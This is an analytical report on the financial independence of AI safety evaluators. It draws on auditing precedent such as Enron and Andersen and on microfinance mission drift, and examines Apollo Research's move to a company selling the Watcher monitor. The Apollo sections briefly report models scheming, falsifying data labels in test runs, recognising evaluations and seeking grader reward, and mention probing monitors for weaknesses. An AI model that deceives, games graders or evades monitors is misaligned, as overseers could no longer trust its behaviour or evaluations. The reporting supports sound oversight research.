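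### A $20 million evaluator

Suppose an evaluator has an income of $20 million a year. Three developers pay it $1 million each, and the other $17 million comes from donations and grants. Each developer provides 5% of the income, and together they provide 15%. The evaluator is well within a 15% limit on income from any one client but exceeds FAR.AI's 10% cap on income from all developers together.

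Suppose the developers also provide $4 million worth of free tokens. If these count as income, the total rises to $24 million, of which $7 million, or 29%, comes from developers. That is nearly twice their share when only fees are counted.

| What counts | Largest developer's share | All developers' share |
|---|---|---|
| Fees, out of $20 million | 5% | 15% |
| Fees and $4 million of tokens, divided equally among the developers | 10% | 29% |
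| Fees and $4 million of tokens, all from one developer | 21% | 29% |
| Fees only, after a $10 million donor leaves | 10% | 30% |
| Fees only, as a share of all fees | 33% | 100% |

If one developer supplies all the tokens, its share is 21%, and the evaluator fails the single-client test too. The value of the tokens is also debatable. An evaluator that had to pay for its own testing might design its experiments more carefully and buy only $1 million worth. At that value, the developers' share would be 4/21, or 19%. An evaluator that reports a share should also report how it valued any free tokens.

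When a large donor leaves, developers' share of the income can double even though they pay the same amount as before. That can push the evaluator over a limit it met the year before, just when it most needs the fees. A strict cap would force it to turn away paying clients while already cutting staff. Without a cap, or with one it felt free to suspend, the evaluator would be tempted to ask those clients for more money.

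The last row applies the accounting rules as written, dividing a client's payments by the firm's total fees, because fees are an audit firm's main income. By that measure, each of the three developers provides a third of the evaluator's fees and would be over the limit. Counting donations makes more sense for judging whether the evaluator could survive losing a client. But the donations may not protect the people who do the testing. If the $3 million pays for a separate team, and donors have restricted their money to other projects, that team depends entirely on developers.

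Suppose the evaluator also has $5 million in reserves that it is free to spend. It could then risk offending any one of its three developer clients, but hardly all of them at once. If one developer stopped paying and costs stayed the same, the reserves would cover the missing $1 million a year for five years. If all three left and the evaluator had to buy the tokens itself, the gap would be $7 million a year, and the reserves would run out in less than nine months.

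### Too few developers to spread the risk

An evaluator funded entirely by equal client fees would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15% of its income, and ten to keep each at 10%. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI to avoid depending on any single client, but warn that the 10% or 15% limits typical elsewhere may be hard to meet because so few companies build frontier models. They say the right limit for AI is "not obvious" and suggest that it may have to be higher. They also suggest that auditors could meet a limit more easily by serving other AI companies or doing other work.

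Depending on developers for income is no safer when an evaluator has few potential clients, even though a limit on that income is then harder to meet. An evaluator that set a higher limit because the AI market is small would therefore need to protect its independence more strongly in other ways.

The likely cost of audits makes the problem worse. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from limited testing to checks that would catch even a determined attempt to deceive the auditor. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second. An evaluator that did one $1 million audit would need a total income of $10 million to keep that client's share at 10%. If it did a $1 million audit for each of three developers and capped their combined share at 10%, it would need $30 million, including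 $27 million from other sources.

A low cap on income from developers limits how far fees can help evaluation grow with demand. If the cap is 10% for all developers combined, an evaluator needs nine dollars of other income for every dollar it takes from them, so fees can enlarge its budget by at most a ninth. Such a cap protects the evaluator mainly by requiring others to pay for nearly everything, and it barely reduces the funding shortage. A 30% cap would let fees add as much as 43% to the evaluator's other income, but an evaluator at that cap would lose 30% of its budget if it lost all the developers.

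Audits at the third and fourth levels, the most demanding, could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues would not rely on a percentage cap for these audits, and they suggest that someone other than the audited company should pay for those at the third level.

Percentage limits also favour very large firms. Accenture, which Anthropic has hired as an evaluator, has revenue of around $70 billion a year and could earn more than $10 billion of that from one client without reaching 15%. No AI developer is likely to pay that much for evaluations, but the careers of the partners who won the contract could still depend on it.

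The energy company Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion, so Enron provided less than 0.6% of it. A firm-wide 15% rule would not have caught the problem, but Enron was a very important client of the Houston office that served it. IESBA now recognises a threat when one client provides a large proportion of a single partner's or office's revenue. It sets no percentage, but it suggests that the client's fees should not significantly influence the partner's pay.

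### Whether judgement changes at 10% or 15%

If 15% were a real tipping point, auditors would be noticeably more lenient with clients just above it than with clients just below it. Researchers have mostly tested a simpler claim, that auditors become more lenient as a client becomes more important to them. Several well-known studies found that they do not.

Reynolds and Francis even found the opposite, as the previous section described, but they had to estimate each client's importance from its sales. *Auditor Independence and Fee Dependence* (Craswell, Stokes and Laughton, 2002) used the actual fees, which Australian companies had to publish. It found that fee dependence, whether measured across the national firm or within a local office, did not affect how readily auditors gave a clean opinion. Publishing the fees may have helped, though, because auditors have more reason to be careful when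 their dependence is public.

A clean opinion is a crude measure, because an auditor can also let a client inflate its profits without changing the opinion. *Client Importance, Nonaudit Services, and Abnormal Accruals* (Chung and Kallapur, 2003) tested for this among 1,871 American clients of the five largest audit firms. It examined unusual accruals, the part of reported profit that does not match the cash coming in and that managers can most easily manipulate. It found no significant link between these and the client's share of the auditor's revenue.

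One explanation for these results is that American and Australian auditors fear lawsuits. *Auditor Independence in a Private Firm and Low Litigation Risk Setting* (Hope and Langli, 2010) tested this by studying private companies in Norway, where auditors face little risk of being sued. It still found no evidence that auditors were more lenient towards clients that paid them more. This is the most encouraging result for AI evaluators, who also face few lawsuits. But a regulator can withdraw a Norwegian auditor's licence, whereas AI evaluators are unlicensed.

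Evidence from China is less comforting. *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China* (Chen, Sun and Wu, 2010) examined the individual auditors who signed reports as well as their offices. Between 1995 and 2000, auditors were less likely to give a critical opinion to a client that mattered more to them personally. This pattern did not continue after 2001, when reforms had increased the penalties for auditors who failed investors. Income from an important client therefore seems to have influenced auditors only while penalties were weak. The penalties AI evaluators face today look more like those in China before the reforms.

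In *Auditor Independence and Audit Quality*, Tepalagul and Lin (2015) reviewed research published between 1976 and 2013 and found no consistent evidence that important clients get easier audits.

The findings of no effect are weaker evidence than they look. A large audit firm has thousands of clients, hardly any of which provide even 1% of its revenue. A study of such firms can show that a slight increase from a tiny share makes little difference, but it provides almost no evidence about an evaluator that gets 20% or 40% of its income from one developer. Important clients also tend to be bigger and financially stronger than other clients, so they may deserve clean opinions more often, and statistical controls may not fully account for this. Finally, audit opinions and accruals would not reveal whether an evaluator had slanted its choice between defensible scoring rules.

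None of these studies identified a percentage at which auditors' behaviour changes, so the caps are conventions. IESBA's code supports this. It sets the trigger at 15% for public-interest clients and 30% for others, although an auditor's fear of losing a third of its fees should be the same whoever reads the accounts. IESBA explains the stricter treatment of public-interest clients by the public's "heightened expectations" of independence. The 15% trigger protects independence in appearance at least as much as independence in fact.

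The honesty condition also suggests that no single percentage could suit every evaluator. Suppose that exposure would destroy the evaluator, costing it all its income, and that each source of income would otherwise last equally long. If s is one client's share of the income, honesty pays when

s < d/q

As before, d is the chance of exposure and q is the added chance of losing the client after an unfavourable report. With d at 0.1 and q at 0.3, the limit is 33%. If d falls to 0.01, the limit falls to about 3%, and FAR.AI's 10% would be too lenient. If outsiders could easily repeat the tests and would catch a softened report half the time, no limit would be needed. A donor therefore couldn't set a sensible cap from fees alone and would also have to consider how well others could check the evaluator's work.

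A limit can still be useful even though the exact figure is arbitrary. An evaluator that has publicly committed to taking no more than 10% of its income from developers can turn down a large contract without first having to judge whether the money would bias it, a judgement that biased people make badly. Outsiders can also check whether the evaluator is keeping to the limit, provided that it publishes the share of its income that comes from developers, the largest share from any one developer, and any free tokens it receives.

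An evaluator can also base its limit on how much revenue it could afford to lose. If FAR.AI had lost all its earned revenue in 2024, it would have lost about 18 days of spending, which its unrestricted reserves would have covered many times over. An evaluator that spends everything it receives and gets 30% of it from developers would lose almost four months of spending. If it had two months of reserves, it would have to dismiss staff within the year, and its managers would know that when they read a draft report on a developer.

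## When the evaluator also sells products or advice

A limit on how much developers pay an evaluator does not restrict what they buy. An evaluator might earn its 10% entirely by testing models, or partly by selling the same companies advice and software. Those sales create conflicts of interest that testing fees do not.

Suppose an evaluator helps a developer write its safety framework, the document that sets out which dangers would make the company hold back a model. If the evaluator later has to judge whether the framework is adequate, any gap it reports is partly its own mistake. Accountants call this self-review. A bigger problem than embarrassment may be that people who overlooked a danger when advising will probably overlook it again when they check.

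A larger sale also gives the evaluator more to lose by reporting honestly. In the earlier worked example, a developer's evaluation fees included a surplus of $200,000 a year, and honest reporting was more profitable if exposure for dishonesty would cost the evaluator more than about $2.4 million. Suppose the developer also buys monitoring software for $3 million a year. Supplying software to one more customer costs little, so perhaps 80% of that is surplus. The client is then worth $2.6 million a year to the evaluator, and exposure would have to cost about $31 million, thirteen times as much, for honest reporting to be more profitable. This assumes that an unfavourable report puts both contracts at equal risk. If a different department buys the software and never reads evaluation reports, the extra risk is small.

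Selling products or advice can also cause mission drift by leading the evaluator to favor research that sells over research on dangers no customer will pay to learn about.

### Andersen's other work for Enron

Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its 2000 audit and another $27 million for other services. The $27 million included tax advice and some work closely tied to the audit as well as consulting, because the American disclosure rules of the time put them in the same category.

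Some of Andersen's other work for Enron led directly to self-review. Andersen had taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so it was checking controls it had helped to run. It also advised on the Raptors, entities that Enron used to keep investment losses out of its reported profits. A committee of Enron's board investigated the collapse and published the Powers report in February 2002. The committee found that Andersen had charged more than $1 million for helping to structure the Raptors and decide how to account for them, and had then failed to provide the objective judgement that should have stopped them.

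Senior Andersen partners also considered the prospect of larger sales when they discussed in February 2001 whether to keep Enron as a client. An internal email about the meeting mentioned that fees could reach $100 million a year, and the partners decided to keep Enron. Carl Bass, an in-house specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and in March Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

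Enron went bankrupt that December. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and stopped auditing. With thousands of clients, Andersen had about as much business to lose from a scandal as any auditor could have. That risk did not protect investors, probably because the partners who wanted to keep Enron as a client did not expect to be exposed and would have borne only part of the loss.

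The Enron case doesn't show that consulting caused Andersen's audit failure, because the $25 million audit fee alone gave Andersen a strong reason to please Enron. The Raptors are better evidence of self-review, since Andersen was judging accounting it had been paid to help design.

### Banning services or capping them

The US Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act bans the auditor of a listed company from selling that client services such as bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems, valuations, internal auditing, management functions and legal services. The client's audit committee must approve other services, such as tax advice, in advance.

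The European Union's 2014 audit regulation, the source of the 15% rule in the previous section, also bans a list of services and caps fees for the rest. Once an auditor has sold a public-interest client non-audit services for three years in a row, its fees for such services in the following year may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over those three years. If Enron's average audit fee had been $25 million, the cap would have been $17.5 million, and Andersen would have had to give up at least $9.5 million of its non-audit work.

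A ban on particular services addresses self-review, which can happen on a very small contract, while a cap addresses the temptation to protect a large sale. Under the cap, the auditor can still earn up to 41% of the client's total payments from other work, and a higher audit fee raises the limit. Applied to AI, the European formula would bar an evaluator that tested a developer's models for free from selling the developer anything, but would let one that charged $10 million for testing sell it $7 million worth of software.

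### Why two studies of the same fees disagreed

In early 2001, American companies began to publish what they paid their auditors, which let researchers test whether selling non-audit services made auditors more lenient. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, examined about 3,000 companies. Those where non-audit services made up a larger share of the auditor's fees were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. They also had larger unusual accruals, a possible sign of manipulated profits. Companies with high audit fees showed the opposite pattern.

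DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied whether auditors who sold more services to a client were less likely to give a going-concern opinion, the formal warning that a company might not survive. Across more than a thousand companies in financial distress, they found no link. Like Reynolds and Francis, they attributed this to auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation.

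Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. If a company fails without a warning, everyone can see that its auditor gave none, and investors may sue. An auditor who lets a client stretch an estimate by a few million dollars will probably never have to explain it. In the honesty condition, d is much higher for a missing warning than for a stretched estimate. Auditors could therefore have been firm about going-concern opinions but lenient about accruals, in which case both studies would be right.

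The link between non-audit fees and accruals may also arise because fast-growing or troubled companies buy more advice and have more unusual accounts, rather than because their auditors are lenient. When Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) adjusted accruals for each company's performance, they found no link between the share of fees that came from non-audit work and accruals that raised profits.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) tested the reasoning behind the American bans more directly, by examining which services were associated with restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. They found no significant link for internal auditing or the design of financial systems, two of the services that Congress banned. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors restated less often, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful about the client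 while advising it. But companies that bought some unspecified services restated more often. The type of service seems to matter, and Congress may not have banned the most harmful types.

Selling a developer other products or advice would be most likely to affect an evaluator's report when the evaluator chooses between defensible scoring rules, the closest counterpart in AI evaluation to an accrual in financial accounts. A false statement that a model is safe would be more like a missing going-concern warning in an audit, because a serious accident could expose it.

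### Apollo Research's reasons for becoming a company

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own aims. It began in 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project, meaning an established charity received its donations and provided its legal status. According to its *18-month update* (2024), it already had income from governments and frontier AI companies, and it was advising those companies on their safety frameworks while testing their models. So it risked reviewing its own work, and depended partly on developers' money, before it had any investors.

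Apollo said then that it was about to leave its sponsor, and an American foundation with its name had just gained nonprofit status. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit (Apollo Research, 2026). It said it had publicly considered such a change since 2023 and had been open with its donors about the possibility.

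Apollo's main reason was scale. It saw fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations, and expected that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Its experience with donors supports this. At the end of 2024 it had enough money for about nine months and was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums year after year. Fundraising had taken its leaders' time away from technical work and management, and Apollo wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries". A company can also offer shares to its staff, which a charity cannot.

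Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, makes a broader argument in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), a personal essay published with the announcement. He expects AI to do much of the work of making AI safe, and estimates that an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for such work in 2026 or 2027. He thinks venture capital usually moves faster than philanthropy. He also expects safety tools to become a large market as AI takes over more of the economy, and wants the leading sellers to be people who understand extreme risks. In his view, companies driven only by profit would act too late, because they would wait until a danger had harmed customers before building a defence against it.

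Hobbhahn also argues that a product can improve the research behind it. A company that monitors AI agents for many customers sees far more real failures than a laboratory does, and can test its methods on them. His argument depends on what he calls transfer, which means that lessons from today's products apply to much more capable systems. He accepts that if they mostly don't, building the product is a distraction. He considers monitoring the most promising area, but writes that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

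This is a strong argument for raising private money to build a monitoring product, since donors have little reason to pay for software that banks and technology companies would buy. The argument is weaker for evaluations, because a nonprofit can charge developers market rates, as Apollo already did, and its income would then grow with demand. METR, which had more staff than Apollo at the start of 2026, refuses developers' money, and FAR.AI raised more than $30 million from donors. Apollo said it raised the investors' money to build out its product.

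### Selling a monitor for other companies' agents

Apollo Research introduced its product, Watcher, in February 2026, along with a partnership with Tailscale, a networking company (*Apollo x Tailscale*, 2026). Watcher monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. It scores their actions and can block dangerous ones, such as leaking a password. Apollo offers it free for Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (*Watcher is now self-serve*), and also sells a version to large organisations. Apollo says on its home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, that Watcher processes trillions of tokens a month for multinational enterprises and for growing companies that build agents.

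Andersen sold its audit and its other services to the same client. Watcher's customers seem to be mostly companies that use AI agents, and sales to them could make Apollo less dependent on developers. If an evaluator earns $5 million of its $10 million income from developers and then sells $15 million worth of monitoring to banks and software companies, developers' share of its income falls from 50% to 20%. Hobbhahn worries that ordinary business customers could pull a safety company away from the frontier, but their business would also make it easier for the company to offend a developer.

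Apollo Research's conflict could still come to resemble Andersen's. *Apollo's product vision* (2026) describes tools for both developers and users of AI agents, so Apollo may one day sell monitoring to a company whose models it tests.

Developers can affect the sales even if they buy nothing. Watcher attaches to Claude Code and Codex, and Anthropic or OpenAI could make that harder or build in a monitor good enough that customers don't need another. In the example above, if all $15 million of monitoring sales relied on developers' agents, developers could put 80% of the evaluator's income at risk while paying only 20% of it. Apollo Research's sales page for Watcher also advertises its past work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and its home page features praise from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A public quarrel with one of these companies could therefore cost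 Apollo software customers as well as evaluation work.

Apollo also has a commercial reason to make coding agents look worse than they are, because Watcher is easier to sell when customers believe that agents are dangerous. This incentive wouldn't reliably cancel out a wish to please developers. An evaluator could exaggerate how often agents misbehave, which would help sales, and still be lenient about a developer's decision to release them.

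Apollo has also tested products that compete with its own. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* describes how, during 2026, Apollo looked for weaknesses in auto mode, Anthropic's system for deciding which of Claude Code's actions to allow, and then in OpenAI's Codex auto-review. Customers satisfied with either product have less need for Apollo's Watcher, so Apollo has a reason to judge both products harshly. Apollo is also helping OpenAI fix the weaknesses it found. It plans to assess monitoring systems mainly through embedded evaluation, which it has begun to pilot at OpenAI. If its embedded team later evaluates a monitor that Apollo helped fix, Apollo will be reviewing its own work.

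The American and European audit rules would cover little of this, because they restrict what an auditor sells to the company it audits. A rule for AI evaluators would also have to cover products that compete with the developer's or need its cooperation. One simple version would bar an evaluator from grading any developer's monitor while selling its own. This would have a considerable drawback, because the people who build monitors are probably among the best at breaking them.

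### What Apollo's safeguards can stop

The PBC charter legally protects directors who turn down profitable work that would damage the mission, but it does not require them to do so. Delaware's law, the best-known model for such companies, requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose. Only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue them for failing to do this, so someone misled by a lenient evaluation could not sue on that ground. One commenter on Hobbhahn's essay doubted that the PBC form adds much, since ordinary companies also sacrifice profit and justify it as good for business in the long run.

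Apollo has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who risked losing his OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so mission directors hold one of three now and would hold two of six later. They can ask awkward questions, record objections and resign publicly, but they cannot outvote the other directors. Apollo's announcement mentions no veto, so they could not, for example, block a sale to a developer by themselves. The staff who write a report, rather than the board, also normally choose between scoring rules.

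A separate product team can keep salespeople out of the evaluators' meetings and developers' secrets away from people building a rival product. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a monitoring team whose research and product subteams "feed into each other". Apollo's job advertisement *AI Security & Control Engineer* places a security expert in the product team and assigns about half of the job to research, including attacks on monitors. This may be a sensible way to build a monitor, but it leaves little separation between Watcher, Apollo's monitoring product, and research on monitoring. Apollo's scheming researchers, who test unreleased models, work in a different team. Both teams answer to the same chief executive, however, and separating them does not protect the company's research budget if sales disappoint.

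Apollo's purchase of the nonprofit's intellectual property gave donors some protection, but it has no bearing on whether Apollo's later evaluations are biased. Charitable money had paid for the work, and a low price would have handed its value to private shareholders. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the property and paid the nonprofit the assessed price. This rules out a price that Apollo simply made up, but Apollo still chose and paid the valuer, as in the auditee-pays arrangement. The valuation may also have missed much of what donors had built, such as a trained team and good relations with developers.

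The choice of investors matters more for Apollo's independence. The venture firm 50Y led the seed round (an early sale of shares in a young company), and other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo named no AI developer among the investors. This fits the policy Apollo had published two months earlier. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars investments and miscellaneous grants from organisations that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also rules out pay that depends on results and keeps people with a financial interest in a developer from working on evaluations of that developer.

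Apollo's rules do not bar an investor that also owns shares in a developer. The rules on financial interests in the evaluated company also do not cover shares in Apollo itself, which employees of a young company commonly receive. A researcher with such shares would gain if Watcher succeeded, and could still take part in every evaluation that affected Watcher's sales. Apollo could extend the recusal rule to monitors that compete with Watcher, but it could hardly exclude every shareholder from everything that affects the company.

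### Findings before and after the change

Apollo's published work is better evidence of whether it has become biased than its change of legal form, which by itself doesn't show this either way. Its research page, *A Science of Scheming*, summarises Apollo's contributions to developers' system cards from August 2024 to October 2026.

| Apollo's system-card entries | Before the change | After the change |
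|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 in 16 months | 8 in 8 months |
| Developers | OpenAI 8, Anthropic 2 | OpenAI 5, Anthropic 1, Google DeepMind 1, Meta 1 |
| Summaries calling the model unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming | 3 | 0 |

Apollo has contributed to system cards about 60% more often since the change, and for more developers. Apollo had said a larger organisation would allow this, but developers also released models quickly in 2026 and would probably have asked for more tests anyway.

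Several later findings would have been inconvenient for a developer. In February, sixteen days after the announcement, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May it reported that Meta's Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, meaning the model often recognised it was being tested. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in only 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples and Apollo had only three days. An evaluator eager to please OpenAI could have presented the same results as a great improvement.

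The same entries also allow a less comforting reading. In its summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo reported no evidence of substantially higher risk than in the models it compared them with. This is a weaker assurance than it gave for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, when it judged catastrophic harm through scheming unlikely. If each model only has to be about as safe as the last, risk can rise a little each time without any single report showing cause for alarm. The July summary for GPT-5.6 Sol gave this relative assurance, and two months later the same model served as the bad example, with its 36% result. The two results could both be correct, since the tests or the comparison models may have differed.

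Commercial pressure is not the only explanation for the weaker wording. As models get better at sabotage, the claim that they are incapable of serious harm becomes harder to defend, and an honest evaluator would stop making it. Apollo had also made relative comparisons as a nonprofit, such as rating GPT-4.5 less risky than o1.

Outside the system cards, Apollo has continued to publish results that developers might not welcome. In a July 2026 paper, it found that the reinforcement learning that developers use in production makes models more inclined to seek whatever they believe their grader rewards. In September, Hobbhahn told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. He may well be right, but the warning also benefits Apollo, which sells monitoring and wants developers to give evaluators more access.

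The evidence on research priorities is mixed. In its May update, Apollo made the general study of how scheming arises its first research priority and put evaluations second, because testing today's models cannot show what the next ones will do. The pursuit of sales does not easily explain this order, since developers pay for evaluations and the theory has no obvious buyer. But Apollo has also built a monitoring team around a product. Its list of main research areas no longer includes interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, although in 2024 Apollo hoped to lead that field outside the large developers. The last interpretability paper on its research page dates from February 2025, eleven months before the change, so the investors are unlikely to be the reason.

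Nine months is also a short time for investors' expectations to affect a company's research. Hobbhahn has described how they might. A company starts by selling safety evaluations to developers, which then ask for capability tests and reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train. Both are more profitable than safety evaluations. He warns that a company can always argue that such a sale helps safety in the long run, for example by paying for more research, and that motivated reasoning makes it hard to tell when the argument is true.

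## How commercial income changed microfinance

Apollo Research became a company only this year. Nonprofits that lend to the poor began making the same change in the 1990s, and researchers have since studied hundreds of these lenders.

Microfinance is the business of lending small sums to people whom ordinary banks turn away. It began in the 1970s with projects in Bangladesh and Latin America that relied on donors. In 1992 the Bolivian nonprofit PRODEM turned its lending business into a bank with shareholders, BancoSol, and dozens of others later did the same. *A meta-analysis examining the nature of trade-offs in microfinance* (Reichert, 2016) reports that the number of microfinance clients rose from 16.5 million in 1997 to more than 204 million in 2012. Critics accuse some lenders of mission drift, meaning that they left the poorest borrowers for better-off ones as they came to depend on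 interest and investors' money.

### Why a lender might turn to richer clients

A loan officer may spend as much time on a loan of $100 as on one of $1,000. If that time costs $30, the lender has to charge 30% interest on the small loan just to pay the officer, but only 3% on the large one. A lender that has to cover its costs therefore has a reason to prefer people who can borrow more.

Investors can add to this pressure. *A Model of Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (2008) describes a lender initially funded by donors who share its aim of reducing poverty. A profit-seeking funder then offers money on a competitive basis. Lending to the poorest earns less, so the lender has to consider moving some of its money into larger, more profitable loans.

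Individual staff can also drift from a lender's mission. Beisland, D'Espallier and Mersland (2019), in *The Commercialization of the Microfinance Industry*, found signs of a "personal mission drift" in which loan officers pay less attention to poorer clients as they gain experience. At ACLEDA, a Cambodian nonprofit that became a bank, however, loan officers used their freedom in the field to prevent large-scale drift, according to *Cambodian Microfinance* (2008).

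A lender can also leave the poor without any pressure from investors, as Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, show with a simple model. Their lender has a fixed budget and tries to make this sum as large as possible:

N₁ + δN₂

N₁ is the number of poor clients and N₂ the number of better-off clients who also lack a bank. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the lender values reaching a better-off client compared with a poor one. If c₁ is what a poor client costs the lender after repayments, and c₂ is the same figure for a better-off client, the lender abandons the poor when

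0 < c₂ < δc₁

If a poor client costs $100 to serve and a better-off one costs $60, a lender with $1 million can serve 10,000 poor clients or about 16,700 better-off ones. If it values both equally, it chooses the better-off clients. If it values a better-off client half as much, 16,700 of them are worth only about 8,300 poor ones, and it stays with the poor. The high cost of small loans therefore causes mission drift only if the lender also places enough value on serving people outside its original mission.

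When serving better-off clients is profitable, c₂ is negative and the lender can use the profit to reach more poor people. Economists call this cross-subsidy, and to outsiders it can look the same as mission drift.

### What a larger average loan can mean

Researchers rarely know how poor a lender's clients are, so they use average loan size instead, assuming that poorer people borrow less. To compare countries, they divide average loan size by national income per head. They also look at the share of borrowers who are women, since women are often the poorest and many lenders set out to reach them. Some studies add the share of loans that go to groups or rural areas.

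Armendáriz and Szafarz warn that a lender's average loan can rise for reasons that fit its mission. In one example, a lender starts with 1,000 poor borrowers who owe $100 each, and its average loan then rises to $229.

| What happened | Poor borrowers | Better-off borrowers with $1,000 loans | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0 | $100 |
| Cross-subsidy: profits from richer clients pay for more poor ones | 1,200 | 200 | $229 |
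| Progress: the original borrowers repay and qualify for larger loans | 1,000 | 0 | $229 |
| Drift: richer clients replace poor ones | 600 | 100 | $229 |

A donor who saw only the last column might withdraw money from a lender that was reaching 20% more poor people. To tell the cases apart, the donor would need to know how many poor clients the lender had before and after, and whether the larger loans went to existing clients or new ones.

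Dividing average loan size by national income per head can also reverse a comparison between lenders. In 2007 the average loan was $79 at Bangladesh's Grameen Bank, the best-known lender to the poor, and $450 at Mexico's Compartamos, which critics often cite as an example of drift. Armendáriz and Szafarz put income per head at $1,400 in Bangladesh and $14,500 in Mexico, so the Grameen loan was about 6% of a year's income and the Compartamos loan about 3%. By this measure Compartamos was lending to poorer people, relative to their country, than Grameen.

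### What the cross-country studies found

*Financial Performance and Outreach* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2007) studied 124 lenders in 49 countries, all of which said they were committed to covering their own costs. Slightly more than half made a profit after adjustments for subsidies and inflation. The lenders differed greatly depending on whom they lent to.

| Type of lender | Lenders | Average loan | Women borrowers | Subsidies as a share of funding | Return on assets |
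|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village banks, where each branch is one large group | 20 | $149 | 88% | Over a third | −8% |
| Lenders to small groups | 48 | $431 | 75% | 28% | −5% |
| Lenders to individuals | 56 | $1,220 | 46% | 11% | 1% |

The lenders that reached the poorest people depended most on subsidies, and only the lenders to individuals made a profit on average. But among lenders to individuals, those that covered their costs best also had greater outreach, making smaller loans relative to national income and lending to more women. Larger lenders to individuals and to small groups, however, made larger loans and served fewer women.

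Cull and colleagues had only one observation for each lender, mostly from 2002, so they could not track how any lender changed over time. Among lenders to individuals, older ones did worse than younger ones on some measures of outreach. This is consistent with mission drift, but the older ones may have served richer clients from the start.

*Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) used rating agencies' records on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008, with several years of data on each lender. The average loan did not grow over that time, even though income per head in developing countries nearly doubled. Lenders also did not shift from groups to individuals or from the countryside to towns. Part of this stability may come from the sample, if agencies rated more lenders with small loans in later years.

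The same study also found the pressure that critics describe. A lender's average loan tended to rise with its profit per client, and even more with its cost per client. Mersland and Strøm conclude that seeking profit pushes lenders towards larger loans, but that cutting costs moves them back towards smaller ones. In the earlier example, a lender that halved the cost of a loan officer's time could afford to make the $100 loan at 15% interest. Some of the link with profit is arithmetic, though, since at the same margin a $1,000 loan earns ten times as much per client as a $100 loan.

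Research published by MFW4A, a network for finance in Africa, found that the most cost-efficient lenders made larger loans and had fewer women clients. It concluded that financial and social goals compete.

Reichert tried to settle such disagreements by combining 274 results from 61 studies. Of these results, 35% showed a trade-off, in which at least one measure of financial performance improved as a measure of outreach to the poor got worse. Trade-offs appeared in almost all results that compared lenders' expenses with how poor their clients were. They also appeared in 30% of results that used a public database to which lenders report voluntarily, compared with 64% of results that used data researchers had gathered in other ways, such as through governments and support networks. Lenders may leave out figures that make them look bad, but the gap could also reflect differences in the studies'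 countries and methods.

In the published version of this analysis, Reichert (2018) examined 623 results and found that trade-offs became less severe as the industry matured. Most of the evidence therefore does not support the claim that microfinance as a whole abandoned the poor. Serrano-Cinca, reviewing later research, similarly concludes that some lenders gave up their mission but doubts that the whole industry did.

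### Nonprofits that became companies

The lenders most likely to have drifted from their mission are those that changed from nonprofits into companies. *From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) tracks 66 of these lenders from 1993 to 2011. Their average loan rose from $566 before the change to $1,368 after it, and it also rose relative to national income per head. Loan sizes had grown slowly before the change, then jumped in the year it happened and the year after.

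Clients also gained something. The interest that lenders earned fell from 39.5% to 33.6% of the amount lent, and D'Espallier and colleagues attribute 3.9 percentage points of that fall to the change itself. Operating costs fell by more than nine percentage points, though the change explains only about one of them. The average number of savers rose from about 8,000 to 53,000, mainly because most countries let only regulated institutions take deposits. Most of the new companies stopped needing donations.

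D'Espallier and colleagues cite three other studies with the same finding on loan size. These studies compared converted lenders with ones that had stayed nonprofit. One study covered 25 of each, and another covered 68 of each. The converted lenders reached more borrowers but made larger loans, and in two of the three studies, women made up a smaller share of their clients.

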